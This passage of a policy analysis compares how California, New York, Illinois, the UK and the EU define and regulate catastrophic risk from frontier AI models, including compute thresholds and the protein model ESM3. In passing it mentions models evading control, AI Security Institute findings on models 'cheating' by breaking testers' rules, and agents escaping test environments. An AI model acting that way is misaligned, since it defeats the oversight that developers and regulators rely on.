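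| Other crimes | Any that require intent, recklessness or gross negligence, with limited human oversight | Extortion, theft, and serious or violent felonies, with limited human intervention | Murder, assault, extortion and theft, with no meaningful human oversight |
| Evading control | Not listed separately | Listed | Listed |
| Catch-all | Yes | No | No |

Between July and September 2025, legislators halved the casualty figure in the definition, which broadened it, but nearly all their other changes narrowed it. According to the September analysis, the bill's supporters accepted the changes to address opponents' concerns.

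The change to the cyberattack wording probably narrowed the definition the most. The July version covered a model that could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", which included helping human hackers. The enacted version covers only attacks that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, so the attack on the payments company probably falls outside it.

Legislators also shortened the list of crimes. The enacted list includes murder and theft but not manslaughter or arson. SB 1047 had covered reckless and grossly negligent conduct, which matters because many AI accidents would involve carelessness rather than an intention to kill. Some accidents may still qualify because the model evaded control, but a model that stayed under control and did its assigned job badly might not fit any pathway.

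The words "scheme, or course of conduct" would have let a regulator add up a long series of small thefts. Without them, the thefts can be added up only if they form one "incident", a term SB 53 does not define.

The July version also had a separate term, "dangerous capability", for a model's ability to help with weapons of mass destruction, carry out or assist cyberattacks, commit certain crimes, or evade control. Amendments that the committee proposed that month would have required developers to publish their thresholds for dangerous capabilities as well as for catastrophic risks. In September legislators moved the capabilities into the definition of catastrophic risk. Large developers now have to describe only the thresholds they use to judge whether a capability "could pose a catastrophic risk". A company might find that its model is very good at helping hackers and still not have to set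 a threshold for that ability, as long as people direct the attacks.

SB 53 kept a broader definition of catastrophic risk in its whistleblower chapter, which repeats the act's main definition but replaces "frontier model" with "foundation model". The chapter therefore protects a frontier developer's safety staff when they report a danger from a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, even though the developer has no duty to assess that model. Such a model can pose a "catastrophic risk" under California's Labor Code but not under its Business and Professions Code.

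### What California requires

SB 53 gives every frontier developer some basic duties, whatever its revenue. It must:

- publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model
- report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk
- refrain from punishing safety staff who report a catastrophic risk or a breach of the act

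The basic transparency report gives the developer's website and a way to contact the company, along with the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. None of this concerns catastrophic risk, so a frontier developer with $400 million in revenue could publish a complete report without revealing whether it had tested its model for biological weapons risks.

Large frontier developers must also:

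- publish a safety framework, which the act calls a "frontier AI framework", and follow it
- add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments to each transparency report, including the results and the role of outside evaluators
- send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months
- give safety staff an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company

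The framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten topics, such as capability thresholds, mitigations, the security of model weights and release decisions. SB 53 sets no minimum standard for any of them. The September committee analysis says the bill simply requires developers to explain "whether and how" they deal with catastrophic risks. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 does not prohibit the release of a dangerous model.

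The duty to follow the framework makes a company's own promises legally binding. If a company has promised to withhold any model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen, releasing one would violate the act. But it would be hard to prove that a company had broken a promise merely to "consider appropriate safeguards", so the act gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks.

Having to publish their frameworks discourages developers from being vague, to some extent. A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so rivals, journalists and employees can see when it drops a commitment. Anthropic, one of the largest developers, made a related argument when it supported SB 53, warning that without the bill, companies with increasingly powerful models could have growing incentives to cut back their safety and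 disclosure programmes to compete.

The summaries of internal use are needed because the transparency reports cover only released models, and a company may use a powerful model for months to write software or do research before any customer sees it. The July version of SB 53 would have made developers publish their assessments of the risk from internal use. The enacted version has them send confidential summaries to the state and exempts them from California's public records law. Trade groups still objected, arguing that a quarterly schedule was unnecessary and that criminals or foreign adversaries might steal the information.

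The narrow definition also limits the ban on misleading statements, because the ban applies to statements about "catastrophic risk" and how the developer manages it. If a company's tests showed that its model makes human hackers far more effective, the company could still state that it had found no catastrophic risk. That statement might be accurate under the act but mislead most readers. The act also exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

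Only California's attorney general can sue for a penalty, of up to $1 million per violation. The September amendments cut that maximum from $10 million. The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers. Smaller developers also have the basic duties, but the act sets no civil penalty for ignoring them. Employees can still sue over retaliation.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups called a $1 million penalty excessive for what might be a paperwork error, and wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct mistakes. Their objection to the amount is weak, because $1 million is at most 0.2% of a large frontier developer's annual revenue, and 0.01% for a company with revenue of $10 billion, though several violations could bring a larger total.

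The opposite criticism, that violations will go unnoticed, is more serious. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the state will have to depend on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions. SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to inspect a company's tests, and legislators removed a requirement for independent audits that would have begun in 2030. A company could publish a good framework, skip half the tests in it and face little risk of being caught unless an employee reported it.

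### How New York and Illinois adapted the act

Newsom described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York has since adopted California's model, and Illinois followed in July 2026, making it the third state with such a law. Legislators in Michigan and Massachusetts have also introduced frontier AI bills, but neither state had enacted one by then.

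The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 used SB 1047's term, "critical harm". Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains that this meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come through a weapon of mass destruction or through a model that committed a crime with no meaningful human intervention. The act also barred large developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

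As Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025, after pressure from the technology industry and on the basis of a text that reduced developers' duties. The legislature then had to pass that text as an amendment. The amendment, published by the New York State Senate, repealed the original article and adopted California's definition, so the 100-person threshold in many 2025 summaries never took effect.

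New York's definition now has a lower casualty threshold and includes models that evade control, which the original did not list. But it no longer covers reckless and grossly negligent crimes in general. New York also dropped its ban on deployment, which was a larger loss because developers no longer have to withhold a model there because of its catastrophic risk, unless their own frameworks commit them to it.

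New York's legislators still kept several important provisions of their own in the amendment, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, combines California's whistleblower protections with New York's registration system and adds audits. The table sets out the main differences.

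| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervising body | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Safety framework | How the developer "approaches" ten topics | "In detail", how it "handles" the same topics | How it "approaches" them, from 2028 |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
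| Registration of large developers | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Whistleblower protection in the act | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

In New York, a large frontier developer must describe "in detail" how it handles each topic in its framework. The July version of California's SB 53 had a similar requirement for "specific detail", but California cut it. A framework that promises only to consider appropriate safeguards might therefore satisfy California but give New York's attorney general grounds to sue.

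Registration gives New York and Illinois a power over companies that California lacks. From January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the regulator's costs. The statement names the company's offices and contacts and, if the company is privately held, everyone who owns 5% or more. The fine for failing to file is only $1,000 a day, which is very little for a large developer, but both states must publish a list of the companies that have filed, so it would be easy to see who hasn't.

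The acts also treat research differently. New York exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI models. In all three states, giving a model to outsiders mainly for development or evaluation does not count as "deploying" it. Illinois adds "researching" to that exception. A company that gives a university access to a model so that researchers can study its effects on learning would therefore not have to publish a transparency report in Illinois, but might have to in California.

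### Illinois's auditors

From 2028, each large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the Illinois act's rules on frameworks, transparency reports and truthful statements. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of frontier models.

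The Illinois General Assembly gave auditors access to all the material they reasonably need, including the unredacted versions of published documents. The company may require auditors to read this material on its premises and may forbid them to take notes. The auditors' report must state whether the company has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the agency and the attorney general.

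An audit of this kind would expose a company that publishes a good framework but skips half the tests in it. It would do less about a company with a vague framework, because the auditor checks compliance with the act and with the company's own promises, and neither sets an acceptable level of risk. A developer could pass the audit and still release a dangerous model if its framework allowed the release.

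Even so, auditors are likely to influence what "catastrophic risk" means. A framework has to cover catastrophic risks, so someone must decide whether a company was right to leave a danger out. If the framework omits attacks in which a person picks the target and the model carries out the rest of the attack, the auditor will have to judge whether that person's role was "meaningful". Auditors who work for several developers may apply the same interpretation to all of them, long before a court rules on the question.

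The Illinois act also lets developers comply by following designated federal requirements instead. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the agency must designate federal requirements that are at least substantially equivalent to the act's own on incident reporting, catastrophic risk and independent audits. California and New York allow a similar substitution only for incident reporting.

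### One definition, several interpreters

The Illinois definition is worded almost the same as those of California and New York (Davis Wright Tremaine calls it "virtually identical"), but different bodies will interpret each one. In California, no agency has a general power to make rules under SB 53, and the Department of Technology's annual review of definitions does not cover "catastrophic risk". The term's meaning there will probably emerge from the attorney general's lawsuits, if there are any.

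New York gave its new office the power to adopt rules to implement the act and to consider additional reporting requirements. The office could not rewrite the definition, but it could probably explain what counts as a "serious injury" or as "meaningful" human oversight. It is part of a department that supervises banks and insurers and has experience writing detailed rules for them. The main sections of the Illinois act contain no comparable power, and the Illinois agency, like California's, specialises in emergencies.

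A rule in New York could therefore change how the definition applies there without changing the text the states share. If the office decided that choosing a target is not meaningful oversight, a large developer would have to assess many more cyberattacks in its New York framework, but its lawyers could still defend the narrower reading in California.

The states' courts could also interpret the list of crimes differently. SB 1047 referred to crimes in California's Penal Code, and New York's original act referred to crimes under New York criminal law. The shared definition does not specify a code, so each state's courts would probably start from their own. In California, assault is an attempt to injure someone, even if nobody is hurt. In New York, it normally requires an injury. In Illinois, it means making someone reasonably fear being hit, and injuring someone is battery, a separate crime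 that is not on the list.

If a model acting alone might injure 60 people in Illinois without warning, a court reading the law very literally could conclude that the danger involved only battery, which is not a listed crime. Most judges would probably avoid that result by reading "assault" in its everyday sense. Until a judge does so, a developer could argue that the same danger belongs in its New York framework but not in its Illinois one.

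## What does the UK use in place of a statutory definition?

No UK statute defines catastrophic AI risk, and as of 6 December 2026 the government had not introduced a bill that would. UK regulators and courts therefore have no statutory definition to interpret, whereas those in California, New York and Illinois share one.

*AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), reports that Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The government repeated the commitment in that year's King's Speech, which sets out its plans for new laws. Mediafax's *Marea Britanie amână reglementarea inteligenței artificiale și plănuiește o lege mai cuprinzătoare* reports that the government first planned a narrow bill, which would have made companies submit their language models for testing to a government body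 now called the AI Security Institute (AISI). In 2025 ministers delayed that bill to stay in line with the Trump administration, and spoke instead of a "comprehensive" one that would also deal with copyright. The government has published neither bill, so it has never had to say which models are "the most powerful" or which harms the law should prevent.

Ministers have not ruled out legislation. In October 2026, AI minister Kanishka Narayan said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, "We will legislate wherever necessary". On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham set out four principles to a committee of MPs: human control, transparency, independent verification and "AI for good". None has a threshold, and the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, contains no promise of a bill. Six days later, Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds argued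 against forcing regulation on AI companies by law, as Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* reports.

In September 2026, Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a private member's bill drafted by the campaign group ControlAI that would ban "artificial superintelligence". Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes the bill's definition of this as an AI system that can "cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" through its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". This is roughly what the American states call evading control, but the threshold is damage to national security instead of a number of deaths. A chatbot that taught a terrorist to make a nerve agent probably wouldn't qualify, because it would not have overpowered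 any authority. The bill was due for its second reading on 13 November. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* explains that such bills rarely become law without government support, which this one lacks.

The government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which Parliament had not passed by the end of November, now has a clause on AI. Accounts of its scope differ. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), an opinion article from October, describes very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and make them test their models. *Cyber security* (Miller), written after MPs debated the bill in late November, describes a power to gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. Even on the broader account, this is a cybersecurity power and would not set a limit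 on how much risk of mass casualties is acceptable.

### Thresholds that companies set

The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments come closest to filling that gap. At a summit hosted by the UK and South Korea in May 2024, companies each promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately reduced. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

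That last promise goes further than California's SB 53, which bans no model. But the commitments do not define "severe" or "intolerable", and they let a company express its thresholds in different ways, such as what a model can do or how likely it is to cause harm. Companies should take advice from trusted outsiders, including their home governments where appropriate, but they make the final choice themselves.

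The resulting policies differ in what they measure and which risks they emphasise, as well as in how strict they are. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found capability thresholds in nine companies' policies, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. xAI and Magic relied heavily on benchmark scores, unlike most of the others. NVIDIA and Cohere emphasised risks in particular fields of use rather than catastrophic risks.

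A company that breaks its Seoul commitments does not break British law, so the British government cannot enforce them. But if a large frontier developer has copied its Seoul thresholds into its SB 53 framework, California's attorney general can enforce those thresholds under Californian law.

### What the AI Security Institute tests

AISI gives the government a view of risk that doesn't depend on the companies' own judgement. The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. It has more than a hundred technical experts, who test models before and after release, and in October 2026 the government announced a further £120 million for it, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

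No statute specifies which risks AISI should study. Before the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) described the risks of frontier AI as "misuse, loss of control and societal harms". AISI's research has since covered chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, political persuasion and how easily users can get around safeguards. These topics are close to the EU's list of specified risks. When ministers changed the institute's name, they also announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, a decision that would have required an amendment if an act of Parliament had listed the risks it should study.

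The same freedom lets AISI start studying new dangers quickly. It has published research on what it calls "cheating", in which a model goes outside its task or breaks the testers' rules. AISI suggests that more capable models may cheat in ways that are harder to detect. None of the statutory definitions mentions this behaviour.

AISI's list of priorities therefore works like a list of risk pathways, but it sets no harm threshold and has no legal consequence. If AISI's testers find that a model gives a novice dangerous help with a pathogen, they can tell the developer and ministers, but they cannot stop the model's release.

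The testers also need the developer's permission to run the test. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that a committee of MPs found in 2024 that AISI had been unable to get some developers' models before release, despite an agreement at the Bletchley summit. Access then improved, and in August 2026 Narayan said that Britain was the only country outside the US with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. But the US government could also block access. The Trump administration stopped testing bodies outside the US from using such models for a time, and Narayan announced only in October that AISI had resumed testing, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

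### The National Risk Register

The British government has an official meaning for "catastrophic", though it comes from emergency planning. The National Risk Register is the public version of the government's assessment of the most serious risks to the country, from floods to terrorism. Officials imagine a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each risk and score its impact from 1 to 5. The table gives the 2023 bands for deaths and economic cost. The government can revise the bands and published another edition in January 2025, so anyone who needs exact figures should check the latest one.

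| Level | Name | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minor | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | Limited | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | Moderate | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | Significant | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Catastrophic | More than 1,000 | Tens of billions |

California's thresholds are far lower. An accident that killed 51 people would count as "moderate" on the British scale for deaths. A loss just over $1 billion would also count as "moderate" on the scale for cost, because it is somewhat less than £1 billion at recent exchange rates. To reach the top British band, an event would have to kill about 20 times as many people as California requires, or cost more than ten times as much.

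The two measures are not quite equivalent. California adds deaths and serious injuries together, while the register scores deaths and other casualties separately. Officials also combine those scores with others, such as disruption to essential services, so a high death toll alone does not determine the overall level. The thresholds also have different purposes. A planner wants to reserve the top level for events on the scale of a pandemic, whereas a legislator who wants developers to look for dangers early has reason to set a lower threshold.

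The register is more precise about likelihood than any of the AI laws. Its lowest band covers chances below 0.2% and its highest covers chances above 25%, measured over two years for malicious acts and five years for other risks. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing 60 people would fall in the lowest band for likelihood and the middle band for deaths. It is unclear whether the same risk would be "material" under SB 53.

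AI has no such score. In the 2023 edition the government treated it as a "chronic" risk, a long-term problem that makes other dangers worse, and in 2025 it moved chronic risks into a separate analysis. Planners would place an AI-assisted attack on a power station under the existing entries for attacks on infrastructure, whichever model the attackers had used. This makes sense for organising ambulances and backup generators, which are needed whatever the cause, but developers can't use it to decide which capabilities to test for. The register also imposes no duties on developers.

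### Existing law as a fallback

A developer whose model caused a disaster in Britain could still have broken other laws. In a January 2026 written answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Narayan listed data protection, competition, equality and online safety law as already applying to AI. Cybersecurity and product liability law may apply as well. The table shows the four areas that matter most after a large accident or attack.

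| Law | Who has duties | Main trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Online Safety Act 2023 | Search services and services on which users share content | A risk of illegal content, or of content harmful to children |
| UK data protection law | Organisations that use personal data | Use of personal data; a breach that puts people's rights at risk |
| Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 | Operators of essential services and some digital services | An incident that seriously disrupts the service |
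| Consumer Protection Act 1987 | Producers of defective products | Death, injury or damage to private property |

None of these triggers depends on how capable a model is or on a minimum number of deaths. The laws are broader than the American definition in one respect, since even a small breach of personal data can lead to a report and a fine. Some penalties are also larger. The maximum under the Online Safety Act is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, compared with $1 million per violation in California. But each law covers only the part of a disaster that falls within its subject.

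The Online Safety Act covers a chatbot if people can use it to search the web or share its output with other users. It may not cover a private conversation in which a model explains how to make a toxin. In December 2025, MPs were still asking ministers whether the act covered chatbots at all, and one complained of "a lot of confusion" (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave the government the power to make regulations on AI safety, particularly on illegal AI-generated content, but Rough reports that the government had not used this power by October.

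Data protection law applies only when personal data is involved, so it would not cover a model that designed a virus without using any. If the criminals who attacked the payments company had copied customers' records, the company would normally have had 72 hours to tell the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator. The model's developer would have had no such duty unless it was responsible for some of the data. Developers of AI agents for consumers have more duties because those agents read people's messages and contacts. In *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*, Malcolm (2026) writes for the regulator that these developers must identify and reduce the risks of harm to users "and the wider public".

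The network regulations require the victim of an incident to report it. If an AI agent shut down a water company's pumps, the water company would report it. The developer would have to report only if it provided a regulated service itself, such as cloud computing. Travers Smith's *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* notes that the present definition of a cloud service has caused some uncertainty. The bill would let regulators designate "critical suppliers" to essential services. Smith argues that this could bring in a developer whose model an energy company uses. That is possible, but it would depend on who the customer was and what a regulator decided, so the developers of two equally dangerous models could have different duties.

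Victims could sue, though it is doubtful whether software supplied online counts as a "product" under the 1987 act. The Law Commission, which advises on reforming the law of England and Wales, proposed in October 2026 that it should. Its consultation runs until 14 January 2027, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). Liability gives developers a reason to be careful, but a court can award damages only after the harm, and damages for a thousand deaths might exceed what a small developer could pay.

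### Should Britain have a statute?

Reynolds's main argument is that forcing companies to submit to testing could leave Britain with rules but "no one to regulate". American and Chinese companies build nearly all the leading models, and he fears they might respond by no longer offering them in Britain.

The evidence for this is thin. Smith cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI finding that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. The UK figure was 7% even though the country has no frontier AI statute. Even if the EU's AI Act explained the whole difference, which is unlikely, it would account for delays to about one release in 25. Such delays matter when attackers and defenders are racing to find the same software flaws, but they fall far short of losing the models altogether.

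Narayan argues instead that laws achieve little unless the state has the expertise to apply them. He points out that Parliament's early laws against child labour in factories failed until 1833, when it created an inspectorate of four. The example also supports his critics, because the Factory Act of that year gave the inspectors a legal right to enter the mills, whereas AISI has expertise but no right of entry.

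The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, wants Parliament to supply the missing powers through legislation in the next session. It also wants a regulator, separate from AISI, that could delay or prohibit a release. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, lists ten gaps in British safeguards, starting with "missing definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds". The committee argues that a government accountable to Parliament should decide how much risk society accepts. Companies currently apply different thresholds and judge for themselves whether they meet them, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

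The committee is right that goodwill doesn't guarantee access, as AISI's experience in 2024 showed. The American block in 2026 is weaker support for a statute, because a British law could have punished a company for refusing to hand over a model, but the company would still have needed the US government's permission. Ministers could reasonably conclude that compulsory testing would have left the company unable to satisfy both governments and made a British release less likely.

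Compulsory incident reporting is easier to defend. Large American developers already have to report critical safety incidents to California, so a similar British duty would add little cost and give them little reason to leave. Burnham wants developers to report incidents rapidly. Yet when his government announced measures in October, it said only that it would "look at" reporting, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. The article also reports an objection from Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, that any duty might apply only to victims such as hospitals and utilities. A hospital may know that its systems have failed without knowing that a model escaped its developer's control.

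Any reporting duty would need a definition of what to report, and the government has a fair point that legislation may not keep up with AI. A list of dangers that Parliament wrote in 2024 might well have omitted agents that break out of their test environments. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* proposes a narrow act that leaves thresholds and reporting formats to specialist authorities, which could update them without a new act. That would answer most of this objection, but it would also let a later government raise the thresholds with much less scrutiny from Parliament.

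## Which models and companies are covered in one place but not another?

The EU's AI Act covers more models than the American state laws do, mainly because its compute threshold is ten times lower. The table shows how both sets of rules apply to three invented models and to ESM3, a real model that designs proteins.

| Model | EU | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model, 2 × 10^26 operations, from a US company with $10 billion in revenue | Systemic-risk duties | All the duties of a large frontier developer |
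| Open-weight language model, 3 × 10^25 operations, from a company with 30 staff | Systemic-risk duties, unless the Commission accepts a rebuttal | None |
| ESM3, about 10^24 operations at most | Probably none | None |
| Language model, 5 × 10^24 operations, as capable as the best | Systemic-risk duties in principle, but probably only after designation in practice | None |

In the UK, none of these developers has a legal duty to assess catastrophic risk, whatever its model's training compute.

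### Counting compute

The method of counting operations matters much more for a model near a threshold than for the large company's model, which is far above both thresholds. Suppose a company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and later uses another 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training rewards its successes. Under the Californian text that AGORA reproduces, the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) has the same rule. The total is therefore 1.1 × 10^26. The later training makes the model a frontier model in both states, but it doesn't change the model's status in the EU, because the original run had already passed 10^25.

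The state laws are less clear if two companies share the work. Suppose one company releases a model after 8 × 10^25 operations and another adds 3 × 10^25. The model probably still counts as a frontier model. But a "frontier developer" is someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold, and neither company has done that alone. On this reading, the model would have no frontier developer, and nobody would owe any duties. A regulator could reply that the second company's total includes the original run, and the wording supports either argument.

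The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally treat a company that modifies another company's model as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. In this example, the second company used 37.5%, so it becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk and must notify the Commission. If it had used 2 × 10^25 operations, or 25%, the rule would normally not have applied. If a modifier cannot find out or estimate the original training compute, the cutoff is instead a third of the legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk.

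The one-third rule is a rough guide to whether a modification has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It does not reliably show how dangerous a modified model is, since removing an open model's safeguards can take only a tiny fraction of the original training compute. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the threshold and expects the rule to matter more as companies spend more on modifying models.

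The guidelines also generally require providers to count all computing that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a company generates 100 private training examples and keeps the best ten, the computing for all 100 counts. The total excludes computing used for safety testing, failed experiments, and training a larger "parent" model whose outputs are used to train a smaller one, a technique called distillation.

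The state definitions don't mention synthetic data. A company that spent 9 × 10^25 operations on training and 2 × 10^25 on generating the training data would have used 1.1 × 10^26 by the EU's method. In California it could argue that only the 9 × 10^25 counts, which would keep it below the threshold.

Developers can estimate the training compute of many language models by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens (the small pieces of text a model processes) and then by six. A model with 250 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens would have used about 3 × 10^25 operations. The Commission accepts a 30% margin of error, so a provider could report 9 × 10^24 in good faith when the true figure was 1.17 × 10^25, which is above the threshold.

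### How many models pass the thresholds?

Developers seldom disclose their training compute, so public counts depend heavily on estimates. Epoch AI lists 33 models trained with more than 10^25 operations, but the newest are from about mid-2025, so the list does not give a count for December 2026. Epoch AI rates nine of the 33 as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and ten as speculative. Eight have no numerical estimate. A further 22 models are probably below the threshold, but Epoch AI could not rule them out.

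Where developers publish too little, Epoch AI often estimates a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For example, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 operations for Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model whose true figure was 7.9 × 10^24. An outsider using that estimate would have wrongly placed the model above the EU's threshold.

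Only two models on the list, Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, have estimates above 10^26. Grok-3's is 4.6 × 10^26. Claude Opus 4's is 1.5 × 10^26, but that figure is speculative, and Epoch AI thinks the true number could be as low as 5 × 10^25. A legal analysis on Mondaq, written after the governor signed the Illinois act in July 2026, put the number of models above 10^26 at "only a handful".

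That count appears to be lower than expected. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about ten models above 10^26 by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 (with a plausible range of 10 to 80), and more than 200 by 2030. Training runs may have grown more slowly than the projection assumed, but secrecy probably explains part of the gap, because the count leaves out models without a compute estimate. The state laws may therefore already cover more models than the public can identify.

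The number of companies the EU supervises is also uncertain. In October 2026 the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, about their safety and security measures, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The Commission has not named the companies, and a company may receive a request for information without having a model with systemic risk.

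### A small developer's open-weight model

The company with 30 staff has trained its model with 3 × 10^25 operations and wants to let anyone download the weights. The training compute is less than a third of the states' threshold, so the company has no obligations under the state laws. Its size makes no difference, because a company with $10 billion in revenue would have no obligations for the same model either.

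The company places the model on the EU market when it uploads it to a public repository that people in the EU can download from. A free release still counts if it is part of a commercial activity. Providers of open-source models are normally exempt from some documentation duties and, if they are based outside the EU, from appointing a representative there. They lose those exemptions if the model has systemic risk. The company must therefore meet the same Article 55 duties as a developer with thousands of staff.

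The company's best way to end these duties is to show that its model is not as capable as the most advanced ones. This might well work in late 2026, because the model's training compute of 3 × 10^25 floating-point operations is slightly less than Epoch AI's estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model in 2024. But better algorithms may have made the new model much more capable than older models trained with similar compute, so the company would need benchmark results. Its duties continue while the European Commission considers the evidence.

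Under the Commission's guidelines, a company can't get a model removed from the systemic-risk class by showing that its safeguards reduce the model's risk. The Commission has rejected Hacker and colleagues' narrower reading of Article 51, although only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point. The Commission's position makes particular sense for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can try to remove its safeguards.

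### The protein model ESM3

ESM3 is an AI model trained on the sequences, structures and functions of proteins. A user supplies part of this information, such as a fragment of a sequence, and the model predicts the rest. Scientists can use it to design new proteins for medicines. Anyone can download the smallest version for academic research, but the two larger versions are available only through the developer's service, which filters requests for safety.

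Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues argue in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) that ESM3's developer should have to assess and reduce the danger of misuse. They divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier, including design and weaponisation. They acknowledge that these judgements are subjective and experimentally untested. They also cite researchers who think today's biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real-world risk.

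The AI Act's systemic-risk class covers only general-purpose models, however dangerous other models may be. A general-purpose model must show "significant generality" and competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". The protein model ESM3 might count as one. Recital 98 treats models with at least a billion parameters and large-scale training as general, and ESM3's smallest version has 1.4 billion parameters. ESM3 can also do several different jobs, such as predicting a protein's structure and designing a new sequence. But all of those jobs are in one field, and the Act does not specify whether variety within a field is enough.

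The Commission's guidelines make it harder to argue that ESM3 is a general-purpose model. A model normally counts as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 operations and can generate language, or images or video from text, whereas ESM3 generates proteins. The guidelines also give a model built only for weather or physical systems as an example of one that is too narrow to count.

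ESM3 may also fall short on compute. Qureshi and colleagues give 1.07 × 10^24 operations for the smallest version, with 771 billion training tokens. The Commission's formula gives only about 6.5 × 10^21 for a model of that size trained once on that much data. The higher figure more plausibly belongs to the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters. If so, the smallest version, which anyone can download, probably falls short on compute as well as language.

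Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act does not currently regulate ESM3 in a meaningful way. As a quick remedy, they propose that the Commission interpret "general-purpose" more broadly and then designate the model. Annex XIII offers some support for this, since it lists biological sequences among the types of input and output that the Commission may consider. They also want the Commission to revise its guidelines. Their other options are to amend the Act so that a model need not be general-purpose to have systemic risk, or to use different laws, such as export controls.

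The guidelines leave more room for designation than Qureshi and colleagues suggest, since a model that fails the usual test can still "exceptionally" count as general-purpose. But applying that exception to a model that works only with proteins would stretch the ordinary meaning of "general-purpose". An amendment would be slower but much safer from challenge in court.

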